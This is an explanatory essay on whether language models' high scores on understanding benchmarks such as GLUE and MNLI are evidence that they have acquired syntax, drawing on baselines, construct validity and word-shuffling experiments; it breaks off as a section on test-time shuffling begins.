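# Is strong performance on language understanding tests evidence that a language model has acquired syntax?

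## What is being claimed: syntax, acquisition and understanding tests

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or following words in text. Since 2018 such models have scored well on tests of language understanding, and many researchers have inferred that the models must have acquired syntax, the rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the premise behind this inference, then questions the conclusion. Linguists generally hold that a person must know the syntax of a sentence to know what the sentence means. So if a task requires a grasp of meaning, a model that does well on it should already have the syntax. Much of the dispute is about what "has acquired syntax" means, because the phrase can stand for at least five different claims.

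### How a language model learns

Developers usually train these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network guesses words in a large body of ordinary text. A training program compares each guess with the actual word, then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error it would make in the same context. Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the first guesses are no better than chance. Nobody labels the subjects or verbs, so any grammar the network learns comes from the text.

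Language models differ in which words they are trained to predict. Google's BERT fills in blanks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked out 15 per cent of the words and word-pieces in each passage, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover them from the context on both sides. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and improved its training to produce RoBERTa. OpenAI's GPT models instead predict the next word, using only the words to its left. This suits them to writing, since a program can append each predicted word and run the model again to get another. Today's chatbots descend from the GPT design.

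All these models use the Transformer architecture. Chang and Bergen (2023) note in *Language Model Behavior* that it does not naturally encode a word's position in the sentence, so designers add a position signal to the input. Experimenters can therefore withhold word order from a model.

After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by adding an output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples of one task, such as film-review sentences marked positive or negative. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, which took at most an hour on a single specialised processor for any of their results. The BERT that scores well on inference is therefore a different network from the BERT that scores well on sentiment, though both started from the same pretrained model. Chang and Bergen leave fine-tuned models out of their survey of more than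 250 studies because a model can pick up accidental patterns in the task's data during fine-tuning, and can even lose syntactic information it learned in pretraining.

### Syntax in three examples

*The dog chased the cat* and *the cat chased the dog* contain the same words, and a reader can tell who did the chasing only from their order. A bag of words records which words occur and how often, but not their order, so it is identical for the two sentences.

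In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb agrees with *keys*, not with the closer noun *cabinet*. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would give *is*. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used such sentences to test neural networks and also measured how rarely they occur in ordinary text. They gave a small recurrent network (an older design than the Transformer) only the common nouns that preceded a verb in Wikipedia sentences. It got the verb's number wrong in only 4.2 per cent of cases overall, but in 46.4 per cent of cases where the last noun before the verb was a misleading one like *cabinet*.

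Clauses also nest inside one another. Linzen and colleagues cite a sentence that begins *the landmarks this article lists here are*. The clause *this article lists here* has its own subject and verb, and it separates *landmarks* from *are*. A speaker can lengthen such a clause indefinitely, so no fixed window of neighbouring words will always contain both the main subject and its verb.

All three examples have a structure that the string of words only partly reveals. *She saw the man with the telescope* has two possible structures, one in which she uses the telescope and one in which the man has it. In *Schrödinger's tree*, a critical review of research on syntax in language models, Kulmizev and Nivre (2022) distinguish this abstract structure from what they call coding properties, the visible devices a language uses to signal it, such as word order, function words and endings. English shows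 who chased whom by word order, while Finnish uses case endings on the nouns, so a Finnish speaker can rearrange the sentence without changing the roles.

A model that handles English agreement well has shown sensitivity to one coding property, which is much less than a grammar. Ignoring word order doesn't show that a model lacks syntax either, because other signals may survive. In *chases the cats the dog*, for example, the singular verb still identifies the dog as the chaser. This reasoning is sound but has limited application in English. When *the dog chased the cat* is scrambled, the past-tense verb doesn't indicate which noun is its subject, so the words alone don't show who chased whom.

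### What the understanding tests ask

The scores in dispute come mostly from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2018. It gathers nine existing English tasks and averages the results into one score. The benchmark is meant to encourage models whose understanding goes beyond "the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs". Six of the tasks recur in the debate about syntax.

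| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Whether a first sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open a second | 393,000 |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 105,000 |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Whether a first text entails a second, yes or no | 2,500 |
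| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 |

MNLI, QNLI and RTE are all forms of natural language inference (NLI), and researchers cite MNLI most. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built it by showing paid online workers a sentence and asking them to write three more: one definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. They argued that the only difficult machine learning problem in NLI is working out what the sentences mean. In one item, the first sentence is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller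 received a third transmission from American 11", the second is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11", and the correct label is entailment.

A reader reaches that answer by understanding both sentences, but one would also guess it from noticing that they share nearly all their words. If the second sentence is rearranged into *American 11 got a third transmission from the Boston Center controller*, the words stay the same but the entailment disappears. A test full of such rearrangements would be hard to do well on without syntax, but MNLI was not built from them. Williams and colleagues trained a syntax-free baseline, a comparison model denied the information that syntax needs. It represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, which discards word order. This model reached 64.8 per cent, compared with 36.5 for always giving the most common label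 and 72.3 for their best model.

Unlike the other five tasks, CoLA directly tests grammar. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected its 10,657 sentences from linguistics textbooks and papers, where linguists had already marked them as acceptable or unacceptable. One unacceptable item is "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" It becomes acceptable without *that*. Scores on CoLA are Matthews correlations, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. Warstadt and colleagues thought a separate test was worth building because, as they put it, competence on applied understanding tasks "does not entail" knowledge of grammar.

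### The summer of 2019

BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE. To find out how much room for improvement remained, Nangia and Bowman (2019) paid non-experts to do the same tasks and got a human score of 87.1. They published this result in *Human vs. Muppet* in May. By early July the best model had scored 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor to GLUE.

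Models did pass the human baseline, but the baseline was modest. Nangia and Bowman gave each worker brief instructions and 20 practice items per task, then took the majority answer of five workers on at most 500 test items. BERT trained on up to 393,000 examples. On QQP it beat the workers by almost nine points of accuracy, but Nangia and Bowman admit that they could not find concise instructions that matched the labels in the data. When they allowed BERT only 500 examples per task, its average fell to 68.5. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the human baselines for the successor tasks in *SuperGLUE* are unreliable too.

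The average also hid a large gap between models and people on GLUE's diagnostic set, for which experts wrote inference pairs to test particular phenomena such as double negation and relative clauses. The models of 2019 reached 0.42 on this set, on a scale like CoLA's, compared with 0.80 for people.

Models had scored higher than people on a test of language understanding, which made it more important to find out what they had learned. Several groups soon scrambled the words in the test sentences and found that fine-tuned models often gave the same answers as before.

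### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who asserts that a language model has acquired syntax may mean any of the following.

1. The model is sensitive to word order: its output changes when words change places. Sinha and colleagues treat this as the least one could ask, at any rate for English or Mandarin. It is a low bar, since a program that merely counts neighbouring pairs of words clears it.
2. The model prefers grammatical sentences, in the sense of giving them higher probability. The usual test is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as *the keys to the cabinet are* and *the keys to the cabinet is*. BLiMP is a large collection of these.
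3. The model's internal states encode structure. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small model that they train to read a property such as a parse tree out of those states.
4. The model uses that structure to produce its answers. Showing this takes an intervention: the experimenter alters the internal states and checks whether the output changes as predicted.
5. The model's grammar resembles a human speaker's, so that it extends to new sentences as a speaker's would.

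Later sections test different claims on this list, and evidence for one may not support another. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) stress in *The Grammar of Transformers* that a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found. Showing that a network uses structure also does not show that it is humanlike. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models represent the kinds of structure linguists posit, but grant that the models' parses can be wrong and do not always generalise as a person's would.

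A GLUE score bears most directly on whether a model uses syntax, but even for this the evidence is indirect. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish whether a model *does* learn some aspect of syntax from given data, whether it *can*, and whether it *needs to* for the task. The argument from test scores depends on need. It reasons that if the task cannot be done without syntax and the model does the task, then the model has syntax. Need is the hardest of the three to establish, because one must show both that syntax would help and that nothing else would be enough.

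It is easier to show that a kind of training can work than to show that it can't. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on hard agreement cases, and they concluded that such training was insufficient. Two years later, another group got good results from a similar set-up, so the earlier failure reflected one particular network rather than next-word training in general.

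Kulmizev and Nivre add that the score belongs to the fine-tuned network, while the claim is usually about the pretrained one, whose parameters fine-tuning has overwritten. They also distrust averages, because common and easy constructions dominate them. Parsers with respectable overall scores have had almost no success on certain rare long-distance constructions. Of the methods they review, they are least hopeful about understanding tasks and think little in that approach is worth saving. Their pessimism seems right for GLUE as evidence about pretrained models. It is less clearly right for a task whose designers have made sure that surface cues give the wrong answer, since there is then some support for the premise that the task requires syntax.

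### The question in 2026

Current models write grammatical prose almost without fail, and Futrell and Mahowald call the models' mastery of normal usage self-evident. The remaining weaknesses are uneven. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) documents grammatical patterns on which models do badly despite a good average score. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models that translate competently are near chance at judging whether a sentence is correct.

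Millière argues that fluency on this scale does not show that a model has acquired syntax, because a network with enormous training data could in principle produce grammatical text from memorised patterns, with no deeper command of structure. Two questions therefore remain, namely what produces the fluency and what a test score adds to the evidence anyone can get by reading a model's output. Most of the research that could answer them concerns older and smaller systems. In Graichen and colleagues' review of 337 studies of syntax in Transformer models, up to July 2025, BERT and its variants supply 58 per cent of the results, most of the work is on English, and only 19 per cent of the studies intervene on a model's internal states.

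## How much a high score can support the claim

The inference from test scores to syntax runs as follows.

1. Understanding a sentence requires knowing its syntax.
2. Passing the test requires understanding its sentences.
3. The model passes the test.
4. So the model knows the syntax of those sentences.

The first three lines entail the fourth, and nobody disputes the third for the models that scored above the human baseline on GLUE. The weak point is the word *requires* in line 2, which means that there is no way to pass the test without understanding the sentences. This is a stronger claim than saying that people pass by understanding them, or that understanding is the obvious way to pass. A single system that passes without syntax therefore refutes the argument, even if it works nothing like the model under discussion.

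If a program that sees only a bag of words passes the test, then either the test doesn't require understanding, and line 2 is false, or understanding doesn't require syntax, and line 1 is false. In both cases the conclusion loses its support, though it may still be true. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance, how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, from competence, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Their example of performance without competence is a student who cheats. An exam mark obtained by cheating isn't evidence that the student knows the subject, even if the student does know it.

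Line 3 has a further problem, because a score is an average. If only one item in ten depends on sentence structure, a model can get every such item wrong and still score 90 per cent. The argument is stronger if the tester reports the score on only the items that depend on structure.

### Fluent writing as evidence

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Some observers argued from its prose, without any test, that it has whatever fluent writing requires. On this view, either GPT-2 implements compositional structure, in which small parts combine by rule into larger wholes, however hard that structure is to find in the network, or fluent writing doesn't require such structure and much of what linguists believed is wrong. They were answering critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who held that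 deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality.

This argument is more careful than the one from test scores because it doesn't assume that the ability requires syntax, but for the same reason it doesn't show that GPT-2 has syntax. A sceptic can take the second option and agree that fluent writing needs less structure than linguists thought. The evidence against the sceptic is that researchers tried for decades to make computers write and their programs produced brittle or comical text, so shortcuts to fluent prose can't be easy to find. But none of those programs learned from 8 million web pages, as GPT-2 did, so it may have found shortcuts that they couldn't.

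Fluent writing is in some ways better evidence that a model has learned grammar than a GLUE score is. Each MNLI item has three possible labels, so random guessing is right about a third of the time. A model generating text chooses each word from thousands, most of which would spoil the sentence. Fine-tuning on MNLI may also teach a model accidental patterns that predict the labels, whereas GPT-2 wrote its prose without any such fine-tuning.

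On the other hand, a model that can't carry agreement across a nested clause may seldom write one when it chooses its own sentences, and readers won't notice the omission. A tester can present such difficult sentences deliberately, which is useful because Linzen and colleagues found that they are rare in ordinary text. A model's prose is therefore good evidence that it commands common constructions, but a test that includes rare constructions is better evidence that it commands those.

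Critics of the argument from GPT-2 pointed to what the model wrote when prompted about a dog's legs, which was that a dog has as many as a man but fewer than a gorilla. They argued that if the model can be this wrong while writing grammatically, its kind of writing mostly doesn't need compositionality. Defenders replied that compositionality, strictly defined, concerns how the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. A system that learns from text alone has no contact with the things words refer to, so the critics' complaint applies equally to every other way language carries meaning. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended a general version of this complaint in 2020. The complaint also has no force against networks that connect words to pictures.

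The defenders took more seriously the objection that neural networks store flat associations and can't represent one phrase inside another. Marcus raised it against some earlier networks in 2001. Syntax is a fair test of this objection because he and most linguists hold that syntax needs nested representations even without meaning. GPT-2's grammar therefore counts against the objection even if the model has learned nothing about dogs. This reply seems right, and it means that the prose can be evidence only of structure.

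Other critics found GPT-2 unsurprising because psychologists had long known that people choose words partly by association, as when *goose* brings *duck* to mind. But association explains how a speaker picks a word for a sentence whose structure is already settled, and nobody had shown that it could also produce the structure.

OpenAI's 2020 studies of scaling made it much less likely that the Transformer is specially suited to language, as proponents of the original case had held. The studies suggested that older recurrent networks might write as well as GPT-2 if they had far more data and computing power, and that Transformers improve in the same regular way on images, video and mathematics. The Transformer's designers also didn't build any known grammatical rule into it. These points do not undermine the central argument, which concerns what GPT-2 can do rather than why its design works.

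### How far a result should move belief

Both arguments become clearer in terms of probability. What matters is the likelihood ratio: how probable a pass is if the model has syntax, divided by how probable it is if the model doesn't. Bayes's theorem gives the rule for changing one's mind:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An undecided person starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model has syntax. Models with syntax pass either test 90 per cent of the time.

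| | Test with a loophole | Test without one |
|---|---|---|
| Models without syntax that pass | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 18 |
| Belief after a pass | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.20 | about 0.10 |

For the first test, 45 of every 100 models would have syntax and pass, while 30 would lack it and pass, so a model that passes has syntax with probability 45/75, or 0.60. This result also depends on how probable syntax seemed before the test. A sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.1 would raise it only to 0.14 after a pass on the first test, but to 0.67 after a pass on the second.

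The two tests differ only in how often models without syntax pass. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which concerns false positives in science done with generative AI, says that "evidence lives in the denominator", which here is the pass rate of models without syntax. If they pass as often as models with syntax, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and passes are no evidence of syntax, however many there are. The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a similar requirement for what she calls a severe test. As *Confirming the Null* (2024) gives her definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the experiment would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. The test with a loophole isn't severe, because a model without syntax would do worse only 40 per cent of the time.

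A large ratio isn't enough to make a test severe, as *Phantom Evidence* also warns. If a researcher runs twenty tests and reports only the one that the model passed, the ratio for that test can be large even though almost any model would have passed at least one of the twenty.

Combining tests can also overstate the evidence. Five passes on tests like the first would raise belief from 0.5 to 0.88 if the tests were independent. If the same surface cue is enough to pass all five, the last four add nothing, and belief should stay at 0.60, where the first pass left it. GLUE averages nine tasks, four of which are forms of inference between two texts, so those four may well share such cues.

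In practice, nobody knows how probable a high score would be for a model without syntax. A syntax-free baseline gives a rough lower bound on what such a model can score, and researchers have found that these baselines score high on several GLUE tasks. A low baseline score is only weak evidence that a test requires syntax, because a better shortcut may exist. If the baseline scores 65 per cent and a model scores 90, the baseline does not explain the model's full score, and the gap is some evidence that the model has acquired syntax. The strength of that evidence depends on how probable a score of 90 would be without syntax.

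A designer can make a high score less likely for a model without syntax by building tasks on which the shortcuts give wrong answers. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* to test the view that language models only recombine familiar word patterns. They described fictional languages with rare or unattested features, gave no examples, and asked GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama and Qwen (in two settings) to follow the descriptions, collecting 50 outputs for each rule and model. Relying on familiar patterns would often have led to the wrong output. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most of the models.

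This is good evidence against mere recombination, but it isn't direct evidence about syntax, because Zimmerman and colleagues count some syntax among the superficial patterns they want to rule out as a full explanation. A high score on a task can be unlikely if one claim is false but likely even if another is false.

### What a failure can mean

In the table, a failure on either test lowers belief in the claim more than a pass on the first test raises it. That depends on the assumption that models with syntax nearly always pass. If a test's format is awkward enough that many of them fail, the evidence from failures weakens far more than the evidence from passes. Suppose that only 60 per cent of models with syntax pass the second test for this reason, while the figure for models without syntax stays at 5 per cent. A pass still raises belief to 0.92, but a failure lowers it only to 0.30 instead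 of 0.10.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three ways in which a competent model may fail. First, the task may demand an unrelated skill. A model asked which of two sentences is better English, for instance, must be able to report a judgement as well as track agreement. Second, the model may have too little computation. They describe an experimental network that completes a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, where larger jars were needed because "the ____ were too big". It prefers *jars* after a few internal steps and the correct answer, *glow sticks*, after more. Third, one mechanism may interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can form a general method for adding and still give wrong answers until further training removes the answers they memorised earlier.

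The best case for syntax comes from tests on nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at long-distance agreement in such clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, large language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

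Poor test sentences can also cause failures. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) retested GPT-2 on parasitic gaps, a construction on which it had done badly. In *which report did you file without reading?*, the phrase *which report* is the object of both *file* and *reading*. With better-controlled sentences and a direct comparison within each minimal pair, GPT-2 appeared to handle the construction more robustly than the earlier results had suggested.

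A model's score also depends on how it is tested. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), models did worst when asked about language, better when researchers compared the probabilities of sentences, and best when researchers read the answer from the models' internal states. The paper treats this last method as the true measure of competence, but that is open to doubt because the method may find information that the model never uses.

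Excuses of this kind could protect any claim from any failure. Millière and Rathkopf accept one only if the supposed obstacle lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Lampinen's experiment meets the first condition, since performance rose once the obstacle was gone. Someone who blames a test's format without trying another format has only a hypothesis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has a capacity.

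### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model. They use the term "construct" for an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about the construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what construct validity requires.

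Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest of these accounts of construct validity in 1955. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of its expected relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Part of the network for syntax is easy to write down. A model with English syntax should keep subject-verb agreement across a nested clause, change its answer when subject and object are swapped, and score the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair above the ungrammatical one. It shouldn't need more factual knowledge than a model without syntax.

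These expectations lead to two checks, which Kearns (2025) explains with mathematics tests in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Scores on two mathematics tests should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity). They should also be more closely related to each other than to scores on history trivia (discriminant validity). Otherwise the tests may measure only a general skill at benchmarks. Measures of syntax already have trouble with the first check. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the results of probes for syntactic structure did not explain how well models did on minimal pairs.

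Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of how a test score is interpreted, not of the test itself. As *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) summarises Messick, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score. MNLI might then be a valid measure of how often a model labels sentence pairs as paid workers do without being a valid measure of syntax. Kane breaks the interpretation into a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns this into a procedure for machine learning, in which researchers state the intended inference, list the conditions under which every step would hold, and argue that those conditions are met.

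Arguing from GLUE results to syntax takes four steps: from the model's answers to a score, from the score to accuracy on similar items, from that accuracy to understanding, and from understanding to syntax. A large, well-sampled test set supports the first two steps but not the last two, which are the ones in dispute.

The third account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, is the most demanding. It requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for language models, because researchers have traced only narrow behaviours to identifiable parts of a network. He also objects that Messick's and Kane's accounts give little help in saying what the construct is. He recommends the nomological account instead.

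His reasons apply well to reasoning or morality but less well to syntax. Subject–verb agreement is a narrow behaviour, so a causal standard is realistic for it, and the way to meet that standard is to intervene on the model's internal states. Linguists have also spent decades working out what syntax is. Someone judging a claim about syntax can therefore use all three accounts: the network to work out what else should be true of the model, Kane's chain to find the unsupported step, and Borsboom's condition to decide what would settle the claim.

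Freiesleben notes that when theory and scores conflict, logic alone can't determine whether the test or the theory is at fault. He advises doubting the benchmark first, because the design of benchmarks is less mature than the theory behind them. This advice helps us choose between lines 1 and 2 of the opening argument. If a bag-of-words model passes a test of understanding, the more likely mistake is the belief that the test required understanding.

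### How well benchmarks meet the standard

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on current practice. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them by keyword and with the help of GPT-4o mini. Then 29 experts chose and assessed the final 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its items and scored answers, and what it claimed.

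Of the papers, 78 per cent defined the ability in question, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53 per cent offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also includes few papers from the years of BERT and GLUE.

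Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems but are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The inference from an MNLI score to syntax is less direct still. They recommend defining the ability precisely, so anyone who makes the claim would have to say whether "syntax" means sensitivity to word order, a preference for grammatical sentences or something stronger. They also recommend measuring only that ability, which would require baselines for everything else the task involves. The error analysis they recommend would be especially informative here, because if a model's mistakes cluster on pairs where the same words appear in a different order, its high average is little evidence that it has acquired syntax.

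Such an analysis requires finding those pairs. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool for this that lets users state what they want to measure and then inspect the relevant test items. Direct tests of grammar need scrutiny too. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) calls it an open question whether minimal pairs reveal genuine syntactic ability, and adopts the working assumption that they do.

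Discriminant validity may be the hardest standard to meet, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In a standard statistical analysis, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns concludes that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size. That explanation is less secure than the pattern, because in one version of the analysis, rescaling the scores without any information about size was enough to split the factor into three.

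One of the 19 tasks, Hyperbaton, comes close to testing syntax. The model has to pick which of two sentences puts its adjectives in the normal English order, such as *a small red ball* rather than *a red small ball*. Kearns tried to predict the best models' scores on each task from their results on the other 18. The error for Hyperbaton was about twice the average, and only two tasks were harder to predict. Skill with adjective order may therefore be partly separate from general ability, although noisy scores would also produce a large error.

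*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks and found substantial problems in some of them. Its discriminant checks don't account for a general factor that could raise scores on many benchmarks, whatever they are meant to measure. The same problem arises when models with high inference scores also do well on tests of grammar. Larger models tend to do better on both, so the correlation is weak evidence that inference scores reflect syntax unless it also holds among models of similar size and general ability.

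## Taking word order away from the task

English conveys most syntactic information through word order, so most syntax-free baselines discard it. Some of these baselines are so crude that they also fail for other reasons, which makes a test look harder to pass by shortcuts than it is.

### Building a baseline

The simplest baseline uses only word counts. Wu, Liu and Potts (2022), in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, gave these counts to a classifier that learns a weight for every word and adds the weights up. On QNLI it was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing and 91 for BERT. On SNLI, an older inference dataset whose first sentences are photo captions, it reached 66 per cent, compared with 33 for guessing and 91 for BERT. The gap between this classifier and BERT should not all be credited to word order, because a classifier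 that adds up separate weights cannot detect that a word in one sentence also appears in the other. Shared words are an obvious clue on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Averaged word vectors do somewhat better. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The average of a sentence's vectors does not depend on word order, but comparing two averages can show whether two sentences are about similar things. Williams and colleagues' 64.8 per cent on MNLI came from a similar baseline that summed the vectors instead of averaging them.

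A partial-input baseline removes a whole sentence rather than the word order. The label in an inference task describes a relation between two sentences, so a model that reads only the second should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent network on only the second sentences of ten inference datasets, and it clearly beat the most common label on six. It scored 69.0 per cent on SNLI, against 34.3 for the most common label, and 55.5 on MNLI, against 35.5. On one dataset it beat the best published model that had read both sentences, by 86.6 to 80.6.

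The habits of the people who wrote the sentences explain this. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers who had to contradict a sentence often used *nobody*, *never* or *nothing*. To write something that followed from it, they replaced specific words with general ones such as *animal*, and to write something that merely might be true, they added an adjective or a purpose. A classifier given only the words and adjacent word pairs of the second sentence scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI. That is slightly more than Wu and colleagues got with word counts from both sentences, so those counts probably captured little beyond the clues in the second sentence.

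Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test into the items their classifier got right and the items it got wrong. On MNLI the best of three leading models scored 87.6 per cent on the first group and 64.1 on the second. Some of that drop would occur anyway, because the items one model gets wrong include some that are hard for every model.

A partial-input model reads its one sentence in the normal order, so it isn't strictly free of syntax. Its success shows that a model can do much of the task without relating the two sentences. Its failure is weaker evidence, because no model can find a cue in half the input if the cue depends on both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that a BERT classifier got 70.1 per cent of SNLI right from the second sentence alone, and 74.6 per cent when the experimenters added a single word of the first. The added word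 supplied a cue missing from the second sentence, and with it the classifier solved 15 per cent of the items it had previously got wrong.

### BERT with shuffled words

The strongest baseline is a pretrained model that receives the right words in random order. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, built one called BoW-BERT, for bag of words. They lower-cased the task's texts, removed the punctuation, shuffled the words and fine-tuned pretrained BERT on them. They reshuffled the words on every pass through the training data so that the model could not memorise any one arrangement, and they also shuffled the test texts. They did the same with RoBERTa. Their work also had a practical motive, because copyright or privacy sometimes allows an archive to release only the word counts of its documents.

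The table gives their results on eight GLUE tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are. CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Averaged word vectors | BERT, shuffled | BERT, intact | Share BERT keeps | RoBERTa, shuffled | RoBERTa, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
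| MNLI | 56.0 | 79.8 | 84.2 | 91% | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| QNLI | 72.1 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 89% | 86.8 | 92.9 |
| QQP | 79.1 | 87.5 | 89.1 | – | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| MRPC | 73.4 | 75.2 | 82.8 | – | 76.6 | 86.6 |
| STS-B | 61.2 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 94% | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| SST-2 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 92.6 | 86% | 85.5 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 54.1 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 57% | 58.8 | 69.9 |
| CoLA | 0.0 | 14.3 | 50.7 | 28% | 10.4 | 58.8 |

The share in the middle column is the part of BERT's advantage over guessing that survives the shuffling:

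share kept = (shuffled score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

Random guessing scores 33.3 on MNLI, so the share for that task is (79.8 − 33.3) / (84.2 − 33.3), or 91 per cent. Chance is 50 for QNLI, SST-2 and RTE, and 0 for the two tasks scored by correlation. QQP and MRPC have no entry because their two answers are not equally common, which makes the chance score harder to determine.

On MNLI and QNLI, then, a model can get about nine-tenths of BERT's advantage without seeing the words of any task sentence in order. A score of 80 on MNLI is no evidence that a model uses word order, and even 90 is weak evidence, since a better pretrained model would probably also do better on shuffled text. Results on QQP and STS-B are similar. Both tasks ask whether two texts are alike, and texts that are alike tend to share words. MRPC asks a similar question, but BoW-BERT beats averaged vectors there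 by only 1.8 points while intact BERT beats them by 9.4, so word order seems to matter more on that task.

Film reviews mostly express their verdict in single words, and BERT keeps 86 per cent of its advantage on SST-2. The 57 per cent for RTE is less reliable. Intact BERT scores only 18 points above chance on that task, so an error of a point or two in either score changes the percentage considerably. The fall to 28 per cent on CoLA is a useful check on the method, because destroying word order should greatly reduce scores on a test of grammar. The score stays above zero, which suggests that even the choice of words carries some information about whether a linguist marked a sentence as bad.

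With intact text, RoBERTa leads BERT by 3.1 points on MNLI and 3.2 on SST-2. With shuffled text, its lead on MNLI shrinks to 1.3 points, and it falls behind BERT on SST-2. Part of the newer model's advantage therefore depended on something missing from the shuffled text. This may not be word order alone, because Hessel and Schofield also removed capitals and punctuation, and RoBERTa, unlike the lower-cased version of BERT, distinguishes capitals.

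On GLUE's expert-written diagnostic set, BoW-BERT lost everything on double negation (from 31.7 to −4.3) and a good part of its score on quantifiers such as *all* and *some* (from 61.8 to 46.1). But on the items about predicate-argument structure, roughly who did what to whom, BERT scored 39.2 with word order and 39.1 without it. Syntax should matter most on those items, yet BERT's modest success on them apparently didn't depend on word order.

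### Shuffling only at test time

BoW-BERT had a chance to adapt to shuffled text, so its scores show how far a model can get on the task without word order. To study the model rather than the task, researchers use a different experiment, in which they fine-tune the model on normal text, shuffle only the test sentences, and check whether its answers change.

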